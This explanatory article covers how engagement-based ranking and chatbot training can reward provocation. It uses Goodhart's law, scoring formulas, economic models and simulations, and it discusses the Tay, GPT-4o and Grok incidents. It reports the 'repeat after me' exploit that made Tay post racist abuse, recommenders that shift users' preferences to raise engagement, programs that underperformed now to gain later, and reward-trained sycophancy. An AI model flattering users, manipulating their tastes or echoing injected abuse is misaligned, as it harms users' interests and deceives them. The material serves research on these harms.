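# How optimising for engagement can reward provocative and extreme content

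## Engagement, proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is measurable user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, ratings, time spent and return visits. Most large social media companies order their users' feeds by the engagement each post is likely to produce, and some chatbot developers use similar signals to decide what kind of reply a model should give. Both use an engagement objective, a target that scores a system by how much engagement its outputs produce. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) write in *Bridging Systems* that clicks and comments are often an effective guide to what people want, but that rewarding engagement can also encourage people to make misleading, outrageous or addictive content.

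Beyond clicks, the companies want advertising revenue and users who come back, and some also have civic goals. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that these aims are of little use to a program that must pick the next post for one person, because nobody can trace the effect of a single pick on revenue or loyalty months later. Clicks and swipes, by contrast, can be recorded within seconds for every post, at almost no cost. He estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that session length, engagement and daily return visits measure the attention that a platform can sell to advertisers.

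Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. It stands in for both a company's revenue and what users value, and it can be a good proxy for one but a poor proxy for the other.

### How a feed ranks posts

A ranking algorithm scores candidate posts or videos and orders a user's feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When someone opens the main feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts from both accounts the person follows and strangers' accounts that match the person's interests. Models then estimate how the person would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements.

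The score itself is simple arithmetic. For each post the program estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

It then sorts the posts by score. X's (2026) documentation for its newer system lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, pausing on a post and following its author. The list also includes blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights. The probabilities come from records of past behaviour. According to Narayanan, the models in effect estimate how similar users have reacted to similar posts.

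An example with invented numbers illustrates the sum's effect. Of the people who see post A, 10% like it and 0.5% reply, while 2% of those who see post B like it and 3% send angry replies.

| Post | Likes (weight 1) | Replies (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% → 0.10 | 0.5% → 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 2% → 0.02 | 3% → 0.30 | 0.32 |

B appears first. The sum doesn't include people's reasons for replying, so thirty angry replies per thousand viewers count as much as thirty grateful ones. A would appear first if the reply weight were below 3.2. Negative weights can also reverse the order. If 1% of B's viewers would report the post, and a report has a weight of −20, B's score falls to 0.12, below A's. Anger can therefore raise or lower a post's score, depending on whether people express it by replying or by reporting the post.

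Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the underlying property engagement fungibility. Because the score is a weighted sum, a high probability of one action can make up for a near-zero probability of another. Changing the weights alters how much of one action is needed to offset the lack of another, but does not prevent the substitution.

The choice of actions matters as much as their weights. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula apparently had no term for pausing on a post while scrolling. People slow down to stare at things they would never like or share, and a formula that counts pauses gives those things more exposure. X's 2026 list of actions includes a term for pausing.

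Companies usually judge a change to the ranking formula by an A/B test, in which they randomly give users one of two versions of a product and compare what the two groups do. Outside researchers more often compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives to some content relative to a stated baseline. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline because it reflects whom the user chose to follow, but it is not neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often and most recently.

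### How a chatbot comes to follow its users

A chatbot has no posts to rank, but its users can still shape its replies. In the simplest case, a developer feeds users' messages back into the model, either as training data or as text carried into later conversations, and the model may then reproduce what people type, including abuse. This can happen even without an engagement objective.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot on people's reactions to its replies. People compare or rate the replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. The people may be paid raters who work from written guidelines, or ordinary users whose feedback is a thumbs-up or simply continuing to chat. A reward model fitted to users' reactions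 plays much the same role as engagement prediction in a feed. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, while training changes what the chatbot writes and can push it towards replies that no one has yet seen or rated.

A company can also instruct the model to be engaging. Chatbots commonly run with a system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation. Adding an instruction to give lively replies, or to match the user's tone, can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining.

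These routes are easy to confuse after something has gone wrong. If a chatbot repeats insults it has just read, that is weak evidence about training on ratings, because the insults did not come from optimising a score.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, Narayanan recounts that YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012. Clickbait thumbnails, often with sexualised images, became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time.

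Such failures have more than one cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers someone who cares about a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and selects whatever scores above some threshold on M. It distinguishes four variants of the law.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. The most-clicked post, for example, owes its place partly to its value and partly to an odd headline. If value and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a post that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2. Selection still helps in this model, but less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the situation to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to overcome,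 since one can discount high scores with Bayes' rule. That correction does little for a feed, because if the program shrinks every score by the same fraction, the posts stay in the same order.

The size of the shortfall depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so optimising harder for the proxy worsens results on the goal. Engagement is certainly not normally distributed. Narayanan cites a count by Benjamin Guinaudeau and colleagues in which an account's most viewed TikTok video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. This skew makes normally distributed errors a poor default assumption,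 though it does not prove that the errors also have a thick tail.

The extremal variant arises when selection reaches cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary posts, more replies may well mean a better conversation, but the posts with the most replies are hostile arguments. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the risk of extrapolating beyond one's data, and describes it as harder to foresee than the regressional variant because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

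In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy directly without advancing the goal. A platform that sends more notifications gets more visits without improving its posts. Narayanan reports that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Reward models can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers also tend to be long, a reward model may give higher scores for length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

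The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires other people with their own aims. Creators learn what the ranking rewards and supply it. Ovadya and Thorburn call this content engagement-bait: it is made to draw reactions and is often misleadingly sensational. Narayanan gives the example of Fox News, where, according to a former producer, social media staff deliberately chose divisive posts that would draw many comments. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit a metric for aims they already had from people whose aims the reward has changed. Their example of the second group comes from the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. A propagandist who learns to write for the ranking belongs to the first group, while a hobbyist who turns to provocation because the views bring in money is closer to the second.

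### Three gaps between a score and a good outcome

Complaints about engagement ranking often conflate three separate failures. The most technical is a gap between predicted and actual engagement. Predictions for any one person are poor. Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok with little more than 5%. A program that picks the highest of 1,700 estimates will also tend to pick posts that the model has overrated, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. Companies have a strong incentive to close this gap, but a feed that meets its objective more accurately doesn't benefit users if the objective is a bad one.

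Engagement can also differ from the user's own interest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as optimising for revealed preferences, which are what users' behaviour suggests they want. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what users say they want when asked, because much engagement is quick and automatic. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not fit her stereotype of one, then lingers on an angry video and regrets it later. According to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news report from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, researchers have found that X's feed treats outrage as interest in this way. The corresponding failure in chatbots is sycophancy,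 a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that leaves them with a worse plan. Stated preferences are also only a proxy for users' interests, since people may describe the reader they would like to be, and some who say they dislike political quarrels may enjoy them.

The last gap is between the user's interest and society's. Someone may love reading false stories about an election, even on reflection, while those stories harm other people. Ovadya and Thorburn use the economic term "externality" for the incentives that reward divisive behaviour. Ordinary product testing is badly suited to finding such harm, because an A/B test is reliable only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. Damage to an election affects both groups alike, so the comparison shows no difference. Asking users what they value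 doesn't help either if they value the harmful content. One proposal for addressing this gap is bridging, which ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree.

### Provocative, hostile, extreme and false content

Studies of engagement measure several kinds of content that people tend to treat as one in public debate. Provocative content stirs strong emotion, especially anger. Hostile content attacks someone, and researchers call it out-group hostility when the target is the opposing political or social group. Ideologically extreme content is far from the political centre, whatever its tone, and false content makes untrue claims. For example, a calm essay in favour of abolishing private property is extreme without being hostile, a moderate can sneer at the other party's voters, and an invented cure for the common cold may be false without being provocative, hostile or extreme.

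Milli and colleagues measured several of these separately. They asked Twitter users how angry each tweet's author was, whether a political tweet expressed animosity towards the reader's out-group, and where it fell on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), with distance from zero as the measure of partisanship. Li and Gao, who study misinformation, judge a post by the credibility of the websites it links to, because no verdict on a new claim exists when posts are ranked. Their measure therefore penalises a post for linking to an accurate article on a disreputable site, and it misses false claims made without a link.

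Effects on people also need careful definition. Ideological polarization is the distance between people's policy positions. Affective polarization is dislike of supporters of the other political side, and it can grow even when policy positions don't change. Researchers usually measure it with surveys.

The same formula can even have opposite effects on different kinds of content. In the invented example, post B wins because it draws so many replies. But Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 US election with equal total engagement, and found that replies made up 33.0% of engagement for tweets with low-credibility links and 46.4% for tweets with high-credibility ones. Weighting replies heavily would therefore favour the angry post in the example but, other things being equal, the more credible sources in the election data.

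## Theoretical models of why engagement favours provocation

Provocation can raise engagement while leaving the user worse off. A ranking based only on total engagement therefore gives provocative posts an advantage, even if nobody at the company intends it. This differs from the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which the gap between engagement and value is harmless noise.

### Selecting on value plus provocation

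Suppose the engagement that a post draws is the sum of its value to the user, V, and its provocation, P:

E = V + P

V and P are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Posts therefore differ more in how provocative they are than in how good they are, and a negative P simply means that a post is milder than average. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, are 1 and 4, so the variance of E is 5. With bell curves, each part's expected share of a given score equals its share of the variance:

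expected V given E = (1/5) × E

expected P given E = (4/5) × E

A post with an engagement score of 4 therefore has an expected value of 0.8 and an expected provocation of 3.2. If provocation did not harm the user, this post would be better than a random one, since the average post has a value of zero. But if each unit of provocation reduces the net value to the user by 0.5, the post's expected net value is 0.8 − 0.5 × 3.2 = −0.8, which is worse than a random post.

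The result depends on the cost of provocation and on how much each part varies. If a unit of provocation costs c, then

expected net value given E = E × (variance of V − c × variance of P) / (variance of V + variance of P)

High-scoring posts are worse than random ones when c exceeds the variance of V divided by the variance of P, which is 0.25 in the example. If value and provocation varied equally, the threshold would be 1, and engagement would remain a useful guide unless a unit of provocation did more harm than a unit of value did good.

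Past the threshold, choosing from more posts lowers the top-ranked post's net value to the user. Among 1,700 posts, roughly the number that X's system considers, the post with the highest engagement score would on average have a score of about 7.6 and a net value of about −1.5. The same pool contains plenty of good posts, and the best one for the user would have a net value of about 4.8, but it isn't chosen because the ranking is based on engagement.

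The shapes of the distributions of value and provocation matter most for the highest-ranked posts. Suppose a post's engagement score is its value to the user plus its provocation. If no post could have a value above 2, a post with a score of 10 would have to contain at least 8 units of provocation. When provocation has a much thicker tail than value, the top posts rank highly mainly because they are provocative, just as any thick-tailed error in a proxy distorts a ranking. If instead a few posts are extraordinarily valuable and provocation is limited, the most engaging posts will be among the most valuable.

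This calculation assumes that provocation raises engagement and makes the user worse off in some way. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which both effects result from how users, creators and ranking systems behave.

### Users who scroll more than they want to

People often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone takes it away.

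In their model, a user scrolls through a stream of items, and the user's impulsive and considered selves compete for control. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after every item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span". They derive two formulas for a user who visits the platform:

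expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the time when the user still wants to be there, and the part with p covers the scrolling that continues afterwards. The considered self can foresee this, so the user stays away if the net value of a visit would be negative.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising moreishness alone has the following effect:

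| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −9) |

Engagement peaks at 15 items, the point at which a visit becomes worthless to the user. A company that tracks only session length would see that number rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

Longer sessions can also be good for users. Starting from the first row of the table, the company could double the session to 10 items by raising q to 0.9, which would double the user's net value to 20. It could also double the session by raising p to about 0.83, which would halve the net value to 5. The company can't tell from session length alone which change it has made.

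In practice, content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If the average value of an item rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user's net value rises until p is about 0.55 and then falls. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to that point.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if the most engaging content differs from what is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users.

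The company in this model wants its users to be happy but misjudges what they want because it relies on their behaviour to work that out. Changing its business model would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. However, the model does not include anger or politics, and it explains the success of provocative posts only if those posts are unusually likely to leave users wanting more. It may also overstate users' foresight, since people who underestimate how long they will scroll could keep visiting a platform that makes them worse off.

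### Creators who compete for engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues take the supply of content as given, but creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this response as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how many "gaming tricks", such as sensational headlines, to put into it. The platform then shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept, and its creator earns a fixed reward. In the simplest version,

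engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a plain item made with no effort. Because γ is below 1, raising engagement takes less effort with tricks than with quality. A user rejects any item whose utility is negative.

Creators therefore add tricks until users are about to leave. To raise engagement further, they have to compensate users with some quality, which lets them add more tricks. As a result, the items with the most tricks also tend to have the most quality. An example is a well-researched article with a misleading headline.

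This changes the earlier calculation, which treated value and provocation as independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, a post with an engagement score of 4 would have an expected value of 1.14 and an expected provocation of 2.86. Its expected net value would be −0.29 instead of −0.8. But the correlation doesn't mean that users benefit from the competition, because creators add quality only to offset the harm from their tricks.

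Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever users are all alike and plain items have positive value. Suppose that tricks take no effort to add and a plain item is worth 1 to every user. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until their items are worth nothing to users. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable items, creators would have no reason to add tricks or improve quality, and users would get plain items worth 1.

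When the model has two types of user, engagement ranking is worse than random in some constructed cases and better in others. An item that less tolerant users barely accept can still benefit more tolerant users. The comparison therefore depends on how much users differ, so the result for identical users is a poor basis for claims about a whole platform.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that when users are all alike, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what users see, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. They therefore suggest that publishing the ranking formula could help users, since creators would need less effort to work out how to game it. They also construct a case with many types of user in which ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement. Ranking by engagement is best for a fixed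 set of posts, but in this case it leads each creator to aim at a narrow group and put little effort into quality, which makes the set of posts worse.

To check the predicted link between tricks and quality, Immorlica and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' survey data from Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger readers perceived in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak: 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. The same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

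### Active minorities in popularity rankings

A small group of very active users can also shape what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a list of ten news articles, each with a political position from extreme left to extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, click on one article and decide whether to "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. Each click adds one point to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus. The articles with the most points appear at the top for the next user.

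D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated how people behave from an experiment with 432 Americans, who saw the articles in random order. Three patterns emerged:

- People clicked slightly more on higher positions. Each step up the list raised the chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article had roughly twice the chance of the bottom one.
- People preferred articles that matched their own politics. Users at the extremes chose a matching article about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists about twice as often.
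- Users with extreme views highlighted more. Those on the extreme left did so after about 50% of clicks and those on the extreme right after about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

The last pattern gives extreme users more influence over the ranking. Everyone clicks exactly once per list, so the extra influence comes from highlights. If a highlight earns a bonus of 100 points, a visit from someone who highlights half the time adds 51 points on average, compared with 36 for someone who highlights 35% of the time. The articles that extreme users like therefore move up the list, where other people click on them more, and those clicks keep them near the top.

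Personalisation strengthens this loop. In the model, it gives left-wing, centrist and right-wing users separate rankings that depend mostly or entirely on their own group's behaviour, so clicks from the other side no longer balance a group's preferences. When D'Ignazi and colleagues varied the two features separately in simulations, both raised the share of clicks on extreme articles and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing users read. Personalisation had the stronger effect on both measures.

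The researchers then tested the loop on 1,534 people, whose choices updated the rankings that later participants saw. One version counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list, while the other combined full personalisation with the 100-point bonus. In the second version, left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist news. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

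Because the two features changed together, this experiment can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding likes and shares. The comparison version also ranked articles by engagement, since it sorted them by clicks. Centrist articles ranked highest there, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. So which behaviour a platform rewards, and whose behaviour affects each user's ranking, may matter more than whether it uses engagement at all.

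The labels in this experiment indicate the news outlet's politics, and polarization is measured by what people read. The results therefore concern ideologically extreme content and provide little evidence about hostile content or people's attitudes.

### Systems that change what users like

The models so far treat people's tastes as fixed. If recommendations can change those tastes, a system that plans ahead can also raise engagement by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender whose score depends on predicting clicks can raise that score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict.

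In an example with invented numbers, a user's interest in gardening produces 0.5 units of engagement a day, and a weaker interest in angry political videos produces 0.2. A system that maximises today's engagement shows gardening. If ten days of political videos would raise the user's interest in them to 0.9, a system that plans ahead would show them instead. It would lose 0.3 units a day for ten days, then gain 0.4 a day compared with gardening, and would recover the loss by the eighth day after those ten days. The objective rewards this plan whether or not the user wanted to change.

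Krueger and colleagues found that a system can pick up such an incentive even if its designers try to make it short-sighted. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and its best guess for each was zero. But a worse guess for one number made the other easier to predict in later rounds. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer training process, which repeatedly compared many copies of the program and kept the most successful ones, the programs often learned to guess less accurately in the current round so that they could predict better in later ones.

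They then simulated a news recommender in which the top article always increased users' interest in its topic, and users returned more often the more it appealed to them. The outer training process made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. This extra change appeared only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the articles' effect on interests. The researchers had built that effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can exploit it, but not that it occurs in real news feeds.

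Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. They argue that some tastes produce more engagement than others, because more content satisfies them or because they are stronger. In their simulation, reinforcement learning drove a whole group of users' preferences towards the same point. A short-sighted recommender, which does not plan ahead, had a similar but smaller effect.

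Carroll and colleagues also tried to separate a recommender's influence from ordinary changes in taste. One of their baselines is how a user's preferences would develop under random recommendations. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as discovering a new kind of music.

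Neither work implies that a taste for provocation is the most profitable one for a platform. A platform might profit just as much by turning people into devoted fans of cooking videos. Tastes are likely to shift towards provocation only if provocative content is unusually easy to supply or unusually engaging.

It is also unclear how many real systems plan ahead in this way. Carroll and colleagues describe long-term optimisation as a growing trend and cite work by YouTube and Meta, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) says that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and that few companies have deployed them widely. That makes deliberate-looking manipulation by the recommender less likely, but a company could produce a similar result by repeatedly keeping whichever version of its feed raised engagement over several months.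 The incentive also extends beyond feeds, since developers can train language models to win an audience's approval.

### Models in which the ranking matters less

Other models cast doubt on ranking as the main cause. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from an apparent contradiction in research on YouTube. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with more extreme videos, yet records of real people's browsing suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

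The simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Far-left and far-right items appealed strongly to small groups, while centrist items appealed more broadly. The recommender used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar users have consumed. Each user received 20 suggestions at a time and picked one.

When simulated users picked at random, as an automated account might, extreme items gradually took up more of their recommendations. For those who started with a far-right item, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to their preferences, centrists rarely received or chose extreme items. Even users who started at the extremes chose no more extreme content than they would have if they had picked the same way from the whole catalogue. On average, the recommender reduced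 consumption of extreme items relative to that baseline.

Both findings about YouTube can therefore be true. A recommender may show niche content to anyone who follows its recommendations blindly, but most people don't choose that content, and the recommender adjusts to their choices. This explanation doesn't depend on politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that harmless niche interests, such as Japanese carpentry, could follow the same pattern.

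The simulation's results differ from those of the earlier models because it makes different assumptions about users and signals. Its users choose what is valuable to them, whereas those in Kleinberg and colleagues' model often keep scrolling against their own interests. Its recommender gives no bonus for likes or shares, so the active minorities that D'Ignazi and colleagues describe have no extra influence. Users' tastes also stay fixed, which rules out the incentive that Krueger and colleagues identified. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not explore many parameter settings, and they compare their work to an "existence proof", since it demonstrates one way to reconcile the evidence but does not establish that YouTube works like this.

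In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) ask whether similar problems would arise without engagement ranking. They created a small social network of 500 simulated users, each a language model with a persona based on respondents to an American election survey. Users could write posts about the news, repost what they saw and follow each other. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed. In the basic version, the other half came from strangers' posts with many reposts, which amounts to a simple engagement ranking.

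The basic network soon split along party lines. About 10% of users held 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more influence, but the average correlation between partisanship and follower count was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in followers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was close to zero.

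Larooij and Törnberg then replaced the popular posts from strangers with the newest ones. Attention became much more evenly distributed, and the most popular account's follower count fell from an average of 203 to 56. But users still followed mainly people from their own party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background. Another version, which favoured posts with few reposts, also spread attention more evenly without measurably weakening the influence of partisan users.

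In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality in attention, but partisan sorting and the influence of partisan users occurred even without it. With a chronological feed, people still choose what to repost and whom to follow, and those choices determine what reaches others. This supports the view that user demand can produce some of the same problems without an engagement objective.

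The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were language models. A model instructed to play a committed Republican or Democrat may behave more predictably than a real person with the same background. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same broad patterns, so the results are less likely to come from a quirk of one model, though they could still come from a tendency that all three share.

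### From possible mechanisms to real effects

Models can show that a mechanism is possible and identify the conditions it needs. In the model that sums value and provocation, the result changes sign when a unit of provocation reduces users' welfare by more than 0.25. In the game between creators, it can change sign when a second type of user joins. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, it changes sign when users stop picking at random. Researchers therefore need to measure, on real platforms, things like how much provocation reduces users' welfare and whether the most active people also have the most extreme views.

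These models cannot establish the size of the effect on a real platform. D'Ignazi and colleagues come closest, because they based their simulation on observed behaviour and then tested it on new participants. Across eight combinations of topic and ranking, the simulated and observed levels of extremism had a correlation of 0.88. The model therefore predicted well which combinations would have higher levels, but only in an experiment where people chose one of ten articles about the same event. A commercial feed has far more content and many more signals. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger there, but describe this as an open empirical question. Carroll and colleagues likewise wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders cause undesirable changes in preferences in practice.

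Simulations can still help researchers decide what to test. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users to compare several possible changes before trying them on people, because browser-extension studies are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access to their data. Larooij and Törnberg tested stronger versions of each change than a company would probably adopt, and they treat the results as upper limits on each change's effect. Those limits are only as reliable as the simulated users, so a change that fails in a simulation could still work on a real platform.

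## Chatbot incidents: Tay, GPT-4o and Grok

Three chatbot failures offer some evidence from outside simulations. Microsoft's Tay posted racist abuse in 2016, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively in April 2025, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. All three companies wanted their chatbots to be engaging, but only GPT-4o is a clear case of a company optimising a model on users' reactions, which mainly produced flattery. Many of Tay's worst posts repeated text that users had dictated, and xAI blamed Grok's posts on written instructions.

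### Tay's first and last day

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes Microsoft's pitch that Tay would "engage and entertain people" and get smarter the more they chatted with it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft trained it on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to individual users.

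Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and goaded it more or less at random for nearly six hours. Thomas found no sign that this had corrupted it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever someone typed after giving it the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions appeared on 4chan.

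People then dictated racist, misogynistic and antisemitic remarks. According to *Repeat After Me* (2016), an analysis on the security blog flyingpenguin, they shared screenshots of Tay's last reply without the command that had produced it. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours and signed off shortly after midnight. Later that morning, Microsoft began deleting the most offensive tweets.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first described Tay as a learning system "designed for human engagement" and attributed the inappropriate replies to the way some people were talking to it. In another statement, quoted in WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse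 but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not say what the oversight was.

### How much Tay learned from its users

Users dictated much of Tay's worst material. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) looked through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied users. The writer at flyingpenguin, who analysed tens of thousands of the tweets, concluded that the cause was "almost always" dictation. Thomas at first believed that Tay also reused dictated text in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

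Tay also gave some offensive replies without the command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up", according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. IEEE Spectrum treats the Gervais reply as evidence that Tay had learned the trolls' language. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, likewise describes the episode as an attack that skewed Tay's training data.

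The Gervais reply is weak evidence for that reading, because Tay could have assembled it from its original training data. Thomas thought it looked like a typical garbled sentence from a program that draws on a large body of text. Better evidence would be Tay repeating to someone else, without the command, a distinctive phrase that users had taught it. Within 15 hours, Tay also both called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", which looks more like undirected imitation than a steady shift towards hostility.

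Tay may still have learned some abuse. Microsoft said the chatbot was learning, and Thomas cites another developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live, apparently because of one abusive user. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft's deletions made it harder for outsiders to check. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

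Either way, Tay was copying its input, and Microsoft's statements don't mention a score based on users' reactions. A bot can fail in the same way without any learning. Ingram recalls that in 2015 Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot, meant to retweet fans' messages, to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

The desire for engagement may have influenced Tay's design. Ingram suggests that Microsoft made Tay repeat users' statements to draw them into conversation. Thomas instead guessed that the "repeat after me" feature was left over from early development, which proper software testing should have caught. Ingram also wrote that Microsoft had apparently not filtered out slurs, although Thomas found that Tay had a special rule for at least one contentious topic, the "Gamergate" controversy over sexism in the games industry.

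Microsoft was much more cautious with Tay's successor, Zo, which it released in December 2016. Zo avoided subjects such as politics and religion, and it left the conversation if a user kept raising them.

### XiaoIce, the chatbot that inspired Tay

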